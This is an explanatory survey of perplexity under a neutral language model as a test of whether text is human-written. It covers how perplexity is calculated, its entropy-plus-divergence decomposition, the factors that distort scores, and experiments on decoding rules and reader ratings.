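# Perplexity under a neutral language model as a test of whether text looks human

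## What perplexity measures and how it is calculated

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The higher the probabilities it assigns to the words that do come next, the lower the perplexity.

Engineers have long used perplexity to grade language models. Since January 2023, when the detector GPTZero opened to the public, people have also used it to test authorship, by scoring a text under a model that did not write it and taking the result as a sign of whether a person or a machine did. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes both uses. When used to test a text, perplexity measures how closely the text matches the kind of text on which the model was trained. This definition does not refer to people or machines, so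 concluding from a close match that a machine wrote the text requires further evidence.

### From tokens to a single number

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. To score an existing text, one runs it through the model, without generating any new text, and looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position.

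The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/4 costs two, and a certain token costs nothing. The average surprisal per token is the log-perplexity of the text. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens scored, and the sum runs over all of them.

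Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. Their average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. This means the text was as hard to predict as rolls of a fair four-sided die. The formula above uses natural logarithms, which give an average of 1.386 nats, but the perplexity is the same because exp(1.386) is also 4.

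Surprisal is much more uneven in real sentences. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* (2024), a programming walkthrough, uses the open model Falcon-7B-Instruct to score the opening of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara astrophysicist. The first 100 characters make 26 tokens, of which 25 get a score, since nothing precedes the first. The lowest surprisal is 0.03 nats (a probability of about 97%) and the highest is 11.5 (about one in 100,000). The total is 98.9 nats, so the average is just under 4 and the perplexity is about 52. Six tokens account for well over half of the total, and one of them scores high only because the 100-character limit cuts off the word "groundbreaking". The cut-off piece has a surprisal of 8.9 nats, while the token at the same place in the full text has 0.5. Using the full text's token instead would lower the perplexity to about 37.

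Papers use the names of these quantities loosely. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Binoculars detector, gives the whole capybara paragraph a "perplexity" of 2.20, but that is its log-perplexity. Its perplexity is about 9. In *Different Time, Different Language*, a study of Czech texts, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) call log-perplexity "entropy". They prefer it to perplexity because its values roughly follow a bell curve, whereas perplexity has a long upper tail, so a few odd texts can dominate an average.

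### Whose probabilities

To test whether a text looks human, researchers usually score it with a neutral model, one that neither wrote the text nor had access to its prompt. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), for example, uses a small open model that is "entirely independent" of whatever produced the text. The alternative is to score the text with the model that generated it, which *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) calls the white-box setting, as opposed to the black-box setting, where a different model stands in. The generating model's score measures only whether the text is typical of that one system. It is also seldom available, because a teacher or editor rarely knows which system to suspect, and the makers of closed models may not release the probabilities.

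Only testing can show whether a stand-in for the generator is good enough. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 scoring models on text from 15 generators. It used a score related to perplexity that compares the log-probability of a text with that of slightly altered copies. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, OPT-125M, a very small model, came within 0.07 of what the generators achieved on their own text. On ChatGPT's output it reached 0.81, while the much larger OPT-6.7B reached 0.58. The larger model also assigned higher probabilities to the human texts, which narrowed the gap between human and machine text. The generators in that experiment are now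 old, but the results show that a better language model is not necessarily a better neutral scorer.

The classic choice of neutral model is GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It is small, free to download, and older than the surge of machine-generated text on the web. It is also a base model, trained only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests, which shifts their probabilities towards the style of a chat assistant. Al Ali and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with the base version of Llama 3.2 1B because GPT-2 handles Czech badly and is out of date. They did not use OpenAI's GPT-OSS because it has no public base version. Base models are the norm, but Binoculars calculates perplexity with an instruction-tuned Falcon model.

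A scoring model can be more or less neutral. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have had other models' output in their training data. A scorer can also assign lower perplexity to text from a related model. Using the Llama scorer, Al Ali and colleagues found an average log-perplexity of 1.97 for Czech texts by a large Llama model and 2.13 for comparable texts by GPT-4o, and they attributed the difference to the two Llama models being related.

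A low perplexity is a good result when grading a model, although it can be taken as a sign of machine writing when testing a text. In the GPT-2 paper, perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, falls from 29.41 for the smallest version of the model to 18.34 for the largest. The score dropped by more than a third even though the articles and the tokenizer stayed the same. Anyone using perplexity to judge authorship therefore has to consider which model produced the score.

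### What else moves the score while the text stays the same

**The tokenizer.** Perplexity is based on an average per token, and different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to correct for this. The four-token text in the earlier example totals 8 bits, which gives a perplexity of 4. If a second tokenizer split it into eight tokens and the model still gave the whole text the same probability, the average would be one bit per token and the perplexity would be 2. Vocabulary size also affects the result. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens has a perplexity of 65,000 on any text, while one with a vocabulary of 30,000 has a perplexity of 30,000. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit different kinds of text, warns that larger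 vocabularies tend to bring higher perplexities.

The usual remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the text's length in bytes or words. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte, or perplexity per word. This removes the dependence on the token count, but the tokenizer still has some influence. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compared untrained models, which should score the same because they have learned nothing. Bits per byte equals tokens per byte times bits per token. As the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises, but the two changes do not cancel out. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte without any training. Someone classifying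 texts rather than comparing models can avoid most of this problem by scoring every text with the same model. A cut-off chosen for one scoring model cannot be applied to another.

Perplexity tends to be higher for short texts because the first tokens, which have little context to predict them from, make up most of the average. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Scores for passages under 25 tokens varied widely, mostly between 100 and 1,000, and became fairly steady only above about 100 tokens. In one example, two neighbouring sentences about the emperor Nero score 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. If the first sentence didn't help predict the second, the joint score would be about 107, so the difference between 107 and 60.6 is the effect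 of context.

Lengthening a text lowers its perplexity only if the later tokens are easier to predict than the earlier ones, which can happen even when the added text is repetitive or meaningless. When Wang and colleagues added a second copy of the last ten tokens to each passage, the mean perplexity fell from 412 to 36. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports that a short Chinese message scored 17.21 by itself and 5.85 with a long run of nonsense in front of it. Al Ali and his co-authors guard against such effects by leaving the first 50 tokens out of the average and cutting every text at 512 tokens.

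A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once; for GPT-2 the limit is 1,024. Longer texts have to be split into sections, and if the sections don't overlap, the model predicts the start of each one without seeing the text before it. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of Hugging Face's software documentation, reports that GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 when the text is split into separate blocks. The perplexity falls to 16.44 when the window moves forward 512 tokens at a time, so that tokens after the opening stretch have at least 512 before them.

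A chatbot's text is usually scored without the prompt that produced it, which can raise its perplexity. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Given a request for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist, a paragraph on that subject is quite predictable. Without the request, "capybara" next to "astrophysics" is very unexpected. Their scoring model gave the paragraph a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text, so a perplexity test would have classified it as human-written.

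Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) measured this effect in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*. They had Llama 2 7B Chat summarise news articles, then used GPT-2 XL to distinguish the summaries from human text by average log-probability, which is log-perplexity with the sign reversed. When GPT-2 XL scored the texts without the prompts, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. With the prompts, it was 0.998. The second figure overstates the method's accuracy, because only the machine texts were scored with their prompts, and each prompt contained the article being summarised. The first figure better describes ordinary use, where the prompt is unavailable. Some newer detectors try to estimate what the prompt would have contributed. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), for example, puts a generic assistant-style context in front of every text.

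### A claim that needs testing

People take low perplexity to suggest a machine, a middling value to suggest a person, and a very high value to suggest that something is wrong with the text, for example that it is garbled or artificially assembled. *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian's early explanation of GPTZero's method, illustrates the lower end with the sentence "Hi there, I am an AI", which a model would probably continue with "assistant" and a person might continue with "potato". The upper end gets less attention, though La Cava and Tagarelli's detector can reject a text as neither human nor machine when its perplexity-based features would be very unusual for both.

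Many detectors have combined perplexity with burstiness, the amount by which perplexity varies within a document. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* explains that people vary their sentences more than models do, whose writing is evenly predictable. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, measures burstiness as the standard deviation of the per-sentence perplexities divided by their mean. Perplexity is unstable on short texts, so such a measure may partly reflect a mixture of long and short sentences.

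Two measures of how well such a test works are AUROC, which summarizes how well it ranks machine text apart from human text, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts it wrongly labels as machine-written. The false positive rate matters most to anyone who could be accused. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the test tends to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested plain log-probability under Falcon-7B on three recent collections of human and machine text and got AUROCs of 0.76, 0.56 and 0.43.

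## Theory: why human text should score neither very low nor very high

The average log-perplexity of a source's text is the unpredictability of the text plus the amount by which the source's word choices depart from the neutral model's probabilities. Human text should score in the middle because people vary their wording, which raises the first term, and because neutral models learn from human text, which lowers the second. This argument does not establish which scores count as the middle, and machine text could reach the same total through a different combination of the two terms.

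### Entropy plus distance

Call the source of the text s and the neutral model r. A source can be a person or a program, as long as one can think of it as producing each token with some probability. At a given point in the text, s produces token x with probability s(x), and the surprisal of that token under the neutral model is −log r(x). The expected surprisal is the average over all the tokens that s might produce, weighted by how often s produces them. Multiplying and dividing by s(x) inside the logarithm splits this average in two:

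−Σ s(x) log r(x) = −Σ s(x) log s(x) + Σ s(x) log [s(x) / r(x)]

The left side is the cross-entropy of s and r. The first sum on the right is the source's entropy, H(s), which is the average surprisal of its output under its own probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(s‖r), a measure of distance. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code designed for another. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Adding up the positions of a text, each given the tokens before it, and dividing by the length gives the same result for whole texts:

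expected log-perplexity = H(s) + KL(s‖r)

A source that can continue in only one way has an entropy of zero. A source that picks evenly from 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 15.6 bits, so its perplexity is at least 50,000 under any model. The distance term grows quickly when the source often uses tokens that have low probability under the neutral model, but tokens the source never uses add nothing, however likely they are under that model. The term therefore stays small for a source that uses only a few of the most likely words.

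Suppose the neutral model gives four words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The table shows what five sources would score.

| Source's probabilities for the four words | Entropy (bits) | Distance (bits) | Expected log-perplexity (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
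| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| 5/8, 0, 3/8, 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |

If the neutral model matched human writing perfectly, human text would score 3.36. The source that uses only the two most likely words scores lower, as people expect of a machine, and the source that picks at random scores higher, as they expect of garbled text. But the source that uses the first word 5/8 of the time and the third word 3/8 of the time also scores 3.36. It never uses two of the four words, which lowers its entropy by 0.80 bits, and it overuses a rare one, which adds 0.80 bits of distance from the model. A score that matches human text therefore does not show that the source uses words as humans do. A longer sample would not help, since the average would only get closer to 1.75 bits, but counting the words would quickly reveal the difference.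 The last source repeats a single word and still gets the highest possible score, because that word is rare.

The capybara problem arises because the missing prompt raises the identity's second term, the distance, however low the paragraph's entropy was for the chatbot. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) describe a "prompt conditioning gap" of this kind, which is wider when the generator follows an instruction than when it continues a passage.

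### How varied machine text is

The identity does not require machine text to score low. When a model scores its own output, the distance is zero, so the expected log-perplexity is just the model's entropy. For human text under the same model, it is the entropy of human text plus a distance. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated if these two values are equal. Under a calibrated model, the model's own text and human text would have the same average log-perplexity, so the averages could not distinguish them.

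Cao and his co-authors had base models of up to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy was higher than their log-perplexity on human text, and the gap widened as the generated text went on. On prose, larger models were hardly better calibrated than small ones. The usual explanation for the widening gap is that a model that samples an odd token has to continue from it, so errors build up. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already shown this upward drift in GPT-2.

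Two common practices, instruction tuning and lowering the temperature (which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens), have the opposite effect. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, both reduced the entropy of the output while making human text harder for the model to predict, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy rather than too much.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect of tuning with the branching factor, which converts average entropy into a number of equally likely choices per token. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning base models into chat assistants typically divided the branching factor by two to five, a drop of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Unlike Cao and his co-authors, they found that text usually became more predictable as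 it went on, probably because they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. So the expectation that machine text scores low depends on how companies tune and run their chat assistants. Text sampled from a base model without that restriction may well score above human writing.

### Long texts and the typical set

An expected value says little about a single text unless individual texts stay close to it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that long texts do, provided that the model doing the scoring is the one that generated them. At each position n, the model has a probability distribution p_n for the next token, and this distribution has an entropy H(p_n). The average of these entropies along a text of N tokens is the text's empirical entropy:

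h = (1/N) × Σ H(p_n)

According to the theorem, the probability that the text's log-perplexity differs from h by more than a given margin goes to zero as the text gets longer, however small the margin. This extends the asymptotic equipartition property, a classic result of information theory, to sources as complicated as language models.

The expected surprisal of a sampled token is exactly H(p_n), whatever came before. The deviations from H(p_n) at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens themselves depend heavily on one another. The variance of their sum is then the sum of their variances, which is at most N × L², where L is the largest possible surprisal. Dividing the sum by N leaves a variance of at most L²/N, which approaches zero as N grows.

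The theorem holds for a fixed prompt. The model must sample its tokens from the same distributions that later score them, with any rule that discards unlikely tokens applied in both steps. Every token that can occur must also have a probability above some floor, such as one in ten billion, since otherwise L would have no limit. The tokens need not be independent, and the statistics of the text can change as it goes on. The theorem does not guarantee that h converges to a fixed number, and two texts from the same prompt can have different empirical entropies.

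The paper uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, to judge how close the log-perplexity should be to h. Let λ_n be the standard deviation of the surprisal at position n, and let λ = (1/N) × √(Σ λ_n²). The probability that the log-perplexity lies more than α × λ from h is then at most 1/α², which is 25% for α = 2 and about 11% for α = 3. The paper derives this bound with an argument it presents as informal, treating positions as independent once the text is given. It proves the convergence theorem separately and formally.

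Mudireddy and his co-authors checked the theorem on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the log-perplexity stayed within 2λ of the empirical entropy in every case they plotted. Some of the Llama texts ran to 10,240 tokens and became repetitive or ungrammatical, but their log-perplexity still converged, because the theorem concerns the text's probability, not its quality. Yang and colleagues found the same convergence in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

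A model's typical set consists of the texts whose log-perplexity lies within a small margin of their empirical entropy. The same paper uses a toy model to show why the most probable text is not in this set. The model has two tokens and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, so its entropy is 0.47 bits per token and typical strings switch about one time in ten. A string that never switches is the most probable of its length, with a log-perplexity of only 0.15 bits per token, but at 100 tokens the model would produce it only about once in 38,000 attempts. A string that switches every time has a log-perplexity of 3.3 bits per token, and one made by flipping a fair coin has about 1.74. The paper calls strings with abnormally low log-perplexity over-typical and those with abnormally high log-perplexity under-typical.

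Mudireddy and colleagues also show that the typical set is a tiny fraction of all grammatical strings. They assume that a model's entropy stays at least Δ bits per token below the maximum that grammar would allow, so the fraction shrinks roughly as 2^(−ΔN) for a text of N tokens. With a gap of just 0.1 bits per token, the fraction for a 1,000-token text is about 2^(−100). Human writing can still fall inside the set, because people write sensible strings rather than picking at random from all grammatical ones, and models learn to imitate what people write.

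### From the generating model to a neutral one

The equipartition theorem applies when the scoring model and prompt are the same ones that generated the text. If either differs, log-perplexity need not approach the scoring model's empirical entropy. Mudireddy and his co-authors used Llama 3.1 8B to score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro, and both came out several deviations above the empirical entropy. This is good evidence that Llama wrote neither text, but it doesn't help distinguish the journalist's writing from the chatbot's.

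Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, proved a corresponding result for text that the scoring model did not write. Log-perplexity converges to the average cross-entropy of the source and the scoring model along that text, again provided that probabilities have a floor. In their simplest example, the source and the scoring model both draw each token independently from fixed probabilities, and log-perplexity converges to the sum of entropy and distance in the table above.

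The theorem's bound on the chance of a large deviation falls exponentially with length, but its constants are large. With a floor of one in ten billion, a text needs about a million tokens before the theorem guarantees that a deviation of half a nat has a probability below 5%. Real scores settle far sooner. For example, the GPT-2 scores of Wikipedia passages settled at around 100 tokens.

A more basic limitation is that the cross-entropy depends on the source's own probabilities, which are unknown for a human writer. The theorem implies that a long text's score will be stable, but only measurement can show whether the stable value is higher for people or for machines.

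### Which scoring model separates people from machines best

The choice of scoring model affects the gap between human and machine scores. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, analysed this for a test that looks for human sentences in machine-written articles. By the identity, the expected human score minus the expected machine score is

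[H(human) − H(machine)] + [KL(human‖r) − KL(machine‖r)]

Only the second bracket contains the scoring model r, so they propose choosing the model that makes this bracket as large as possible. That model would be close to the machine and far from the human writer, so looking for it is a different goal from predicting human text well. If r is closer to the human than to the machine, the second bracket is negative, and a large enough negative value reverses the test.

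Kashtan and Kipnis then argue that the generating model may be the worst choice for scoring. They assume that it is closer to human writing than any other candidate, which is plausible because training aims to reduce that distance. A geometric property of the Kullback–Leibler divergence then implies that the second bracket is never smaller than KL(human‖machine) and equals that value when the generating model does the scoring. They offer the argument informally, as a direction for research.

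This argument is flawed because it accounts only for the gap between average scores, not for how much scores vary. Suppose a machine produces four words with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a human uses all four equally often. When the machine's own probabilities do the scoring, the gap is 0.5 bits. A more extreme scoring model, with probabilities 3/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, widens the gap to 0.9 bits, but it also raises the standard deviation of the surprisals from about 0.8 to about 1.5 bits. No test can beat scoring with the machine's own probabilities here. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, the best test compares the probabilities that the two sources give to the text. Since the human's probabilities are all equal, the comparison depends only on the machine's surprisal.

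The experimental evidence is mixed too. Kashtan and Kipnis used four open models to score sentences from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-2 XL and Phi-2 did better than the larger Falcon 7B and Llama 7B. This agrees with what Mireshghallah and her co-authors found about small scorers, but in their experiment the generators themselves did slightly better on average.

*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) analyzes the best possible test when tokens are independent and the probabilities of both sources are known. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of N-token machine texts that this test misses falls roughly as 2^(−N × KL(human‖machine)), with the distance in bits. In the toy case the distance is 0.25 bits, so every 40 additional tokens cut the misses about a thousandfold. As models come closer to human writing, the distance shrinks and the test needs longer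 texts. An ordinary perplexity test uses the probabilities of only one model, which is usually neither of the two sources.

### Why people might avoid the most predictable wording

The argument for a middling human score assumes that people keep their wording varied. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) observed that human text seldom stays highly probable for many tokens in a row and keeps turning to less likely, more informative words. They suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. Under his maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A word the reader could have guessed gives almost no information, so on this view people "optimize against stating the obvious". They also expect the difference to persist in larger models, because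 models are trained to predict one word at a time.

They call this a conjecture, and their observation also has a simpler explanation. Any source with some randomness will produce less predictable text than a procedure that searches for the most likely text. The two-token model above has no reader and nothing to communicate, yet it almost never produces its most probable string. Evidence for Grice specifically would have to show that people are less predictable than chance variation alone would make them, but in the same paper, unrestricted samples from GPT-2 were less predictable than human text.

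Research on conversation also complicates the second half of the maxim. According to *When redundancy is useful* (2019), there is much evidence that speakers avoid saying too little, but they readily say more than they need to, for example by mentioning an object's colour when it is the only one of its kind in view. One reason, noted in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), is that listeners may misinterpret, so a speaker benefits from some repetition. Information for a listener also differs from surprisal under a model. The colour word tells the listener nothing new, but a neutral model that has only the text may assign it a low probability.

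Under another account, the uniform information density hypothesis, people spread information evenly so that readers can keep up. This is more about how steady the surprisal of human text is than how high it is. Measurements by Cao and colleagues give the hypothesis some support over long stretches, since the average surprisal of human text stayed flat or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to its end. At the level of single tokens, Wang, Rushing and colleagues tracked the entropy of a scoring model's predictions through each text and measured how sharply its peaks stood out relative to the average. Human texts had the mildest peaks and instruction-following machine texts the sharpest.

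This and GPTZero's account of burstiness, in which people write unevenly and machines write steadily, can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Burstiness compares how surprising whole sentences were, while the peaks reflect how uncertain the scoring model's predictions were before each token appeared.

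## Experiments with generated text: decoding, reader ratings and automatic scores

Researchers who generate text themselves know where it came from and can change the generator's settings one at a time. Their experiments show that the perplexity of machine text depends heavily on the rule that picks each token, so the same model can write text with perplexity far below, close to or well above that of human writing. Readers tend to dislike very predictable text, at least in the stories and summaries tested so far. The experiments give much less support for using perplexity to score quality, because repetitive and even meaningless text can match the human value.

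### How the decoding rule moves the score

A language model gives probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to choose one at each step. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues compared the common decoding rules using GPT-2 Large, then a strong model. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They then used GPT-2 Large to score both these passages and the human originals.

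| Text | How the rule picks the next token | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | Extends the 16 most probable partial texts and keeps the best 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy | Takes the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | Draws from the 40 most probable tokens, strongly favouring the likeliest | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | Draws from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
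| Temperature 0.9 | Draws from all tokens, slightly favouring the likeliest | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human | | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | Draws from the 640 most probable tokens | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Pure sampling | Draws from all tokens with the model's own probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |

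A passage counts as ending in a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Sampling with a temperature means dividing the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.9, a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 13 times as likely.

Greedy decoding and beam search both look for highly probable text, and GPT-2's most probable text is repetitive. Holtzman and his co-authors found that the probability of a phrase rose with every repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. A rule that always looks for the most probable continuation is therefore unlikely to leave a loop once it has entered one. When GPT-2 used beam search to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over.

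Pure sampling fails in the opposite way. At each step, the model gives tens of thousands of tokens a very low probability each, but too much in total. If that total were 5% at every position, a 200-token passage would contain about ten of these tokens. One pure sample, about stranded whales, includes the invented word "umidauda". Pure samples averaged about 4.5 bits per token, compared with about 3.6 for human text. Cao et al. later measured the same excess entropy in larger base models.

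Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most probable ones. Hundreds of tokens may be reasonable at one point in a sentence and only one or two at another, so a fixed k can exclude reasonable tokens or admit unreasonable ones. "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced nucleus sampling, which adjusts the number of candidates to the probability distribution at each step.

Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good decoding rule should produce text with a perplexity close to that of human text. This is a weak requirement, because one can tune temperature, top-k or nucleus sampling until the average perplexity matches. They found that tuning temperature or top-k sampling this way made the text less coherent.

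They also had 20 people rate how typical each of 200 passages was for each of several decoding rules, giving 4,000 ratings per rule. They combined these ratings with the model's probabilities in a score called HUSE, which is higher when machine passages are harder to tell from human ones. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, pure sampling 0.67, and top-k with k = 40 scored 0.19. The model's probability is one of HUSE's two inputs, so a rule with an unusual perplexity gets a lower score even if readers like its text. The ranking is not independent evidence that readers prefer text with a human-like perplexity.

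### Beam search under a separate scorer

GPT-2 Large was not a neutral scorer in that experiment, because it had generated the machine passages and was given the openings they continued. Greedy text was bound to have very low perplexity, since greedy decoding always picks the token the scorer rates most probable.

In *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Liu and Liu (2020) trained a dialogue model and used beam search to generate replies to everyday conversations. They scored the replies with a separate model, the smallest GPT-2, without giving it the conversations. The beam search replies were concentrated at low perplexities, while human replies were spread out, with a long tail of high perplexities. The low perplexity of beam search text is therefore not just a result of scoring it with the model that generated it.

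The same study shows that people also write sentences with very low perplexity. To find generic sentences, the researchers scored every sentence in their training conversations. "What do you want to be when you grow up?" had a perplexity of 9.94, "What do you do for a living?" had 12.22, and "I do not know what to say to you" had 12.24. These are stock phrases, and they score low whoever writes them. The dialogue model overused them. In two of the four conversations printed in the paper, it replied "What do you do for a living?", once just after the speakers had discussed a turtle and two cats.

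The authors attribute this to the way models divide up probability. The probabilities at each step must add up to one, so after a word such as "Mr", which many names could follow, each name gets only a small share. A stock phrase has few possible continuations at each step, so its probability stays high throughout. In one test, the dialogue model ranked the real reply against 50 generic sentences chosen without regard to the conversation. The real reply came 44.7th on average, far worse than chance. A better search for probable text would not have helped, because the model itself gave the generic sentences higher probabilities.

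Two annotators then rated replies to 200 conversations on a scale from 0 to 2. The standard model's replies averaged 0.88 for making sense and 0.54 for being specific, while human replies averaged 1.47 and 1.60. The gap was larger for specificity, which fits the idea that very predictable text gives the reader little information.

### What readers rate highly

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a testable hypothesis in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. Their expected information hypothesis holds that text seems human-like when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language, an idea related to the typical set. Text with much less information would seem dull, and text with much more would be hard to process.

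Nobody knows the entropy of natural language, so the researchers used a model's entropy in its place. They used a version of GPT-2 Medium to write stories from prompts and BART to summarise news articles. For each prompt or article, they drew 100 samples from the model and averaged their total surprisal to estimate the entropy. They also generated text with a range of decoding rules, including greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 texts from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy.

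The information content of the human texts and the highest-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the lowest-rated texts tended to contain much less information. The human text and the three best-rated texts for each story prompt fell within one standard deviation of the entropy significantly more often than random samples from the model did. Texts inside this range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it.

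This supports only half of the hypothesis. Readers gave lower ratings to overly predictable text, but fewer than 5% of the rated texts had more information than the range allows, because nearly all the decoding rules favour probable tokens. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly evaluate that region. The lower ratings for predictable text may also partly reflect the loops that greedy decoding and beam search produce, since the study did not vary predictability separately from repetition.

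The study covers only English, two tasks and models that are now old. The range it reports also depends on the prompt and the model that generated the text. Someone who has only a finished text and a neutral model cannot calculate that range, so the study does not give a perplexity above or below which readers would find a text unnatural.

### Perplexity as a score of naturalness

Some researchers nevertheless use the perplexity of human text as a target. Paneru (2026, *Please Make it Sound like Human*) trained models to rewrite machine-style prose to read as human. To create the training data, two Llama models rewrote human passages in a formal style without contractions, and the trained models learned to reverse the change. GPT-2 then scored their output on 1,390 test passages, whose human versions averaged about 50 words.

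| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | Words per passage | Lexical diversity | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.69 | 50.8 | 0.783 | 46.1 |
| BART-base | 26.69 | 48.9 | 0.766 | 30.2 |
| BART-large | 27.15 | 46.3 | 0.783 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.03 | 77.9 | 0.510 | 44.1 |

Paneru interprets the perplexity score of 9.03 as a sign that Mistral-7B's writing is too smooth, and the other measurements also suggest that something is wrong. Its passages are about one and a half times as long as the human ones and use a much less varied vocabulary. Either difference alone could lower perplexity. Paneru also notes that more conventional sentence structure could explain part of the gap in perplexity.

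The BART results are a reason not to use perplexity to rank texts that are all close to the human value. BART-base comes closest to human perplexity, but Paneru had trained it for only ten steps on 128 examples, to check that the software worked, and its output was much harder to read than the human text. BART-large, which received the full training, matched the human passages far better on reading ease and lexical diversity but slightly worse on perplexity. The results table has no perplexity for the machine-style originals, so we cannot tell from it whether rewriting brought the score closer to the human value. Paneru did not ask readers which versions seemed more natural.

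### Generative perplexity and how to lower it artificially

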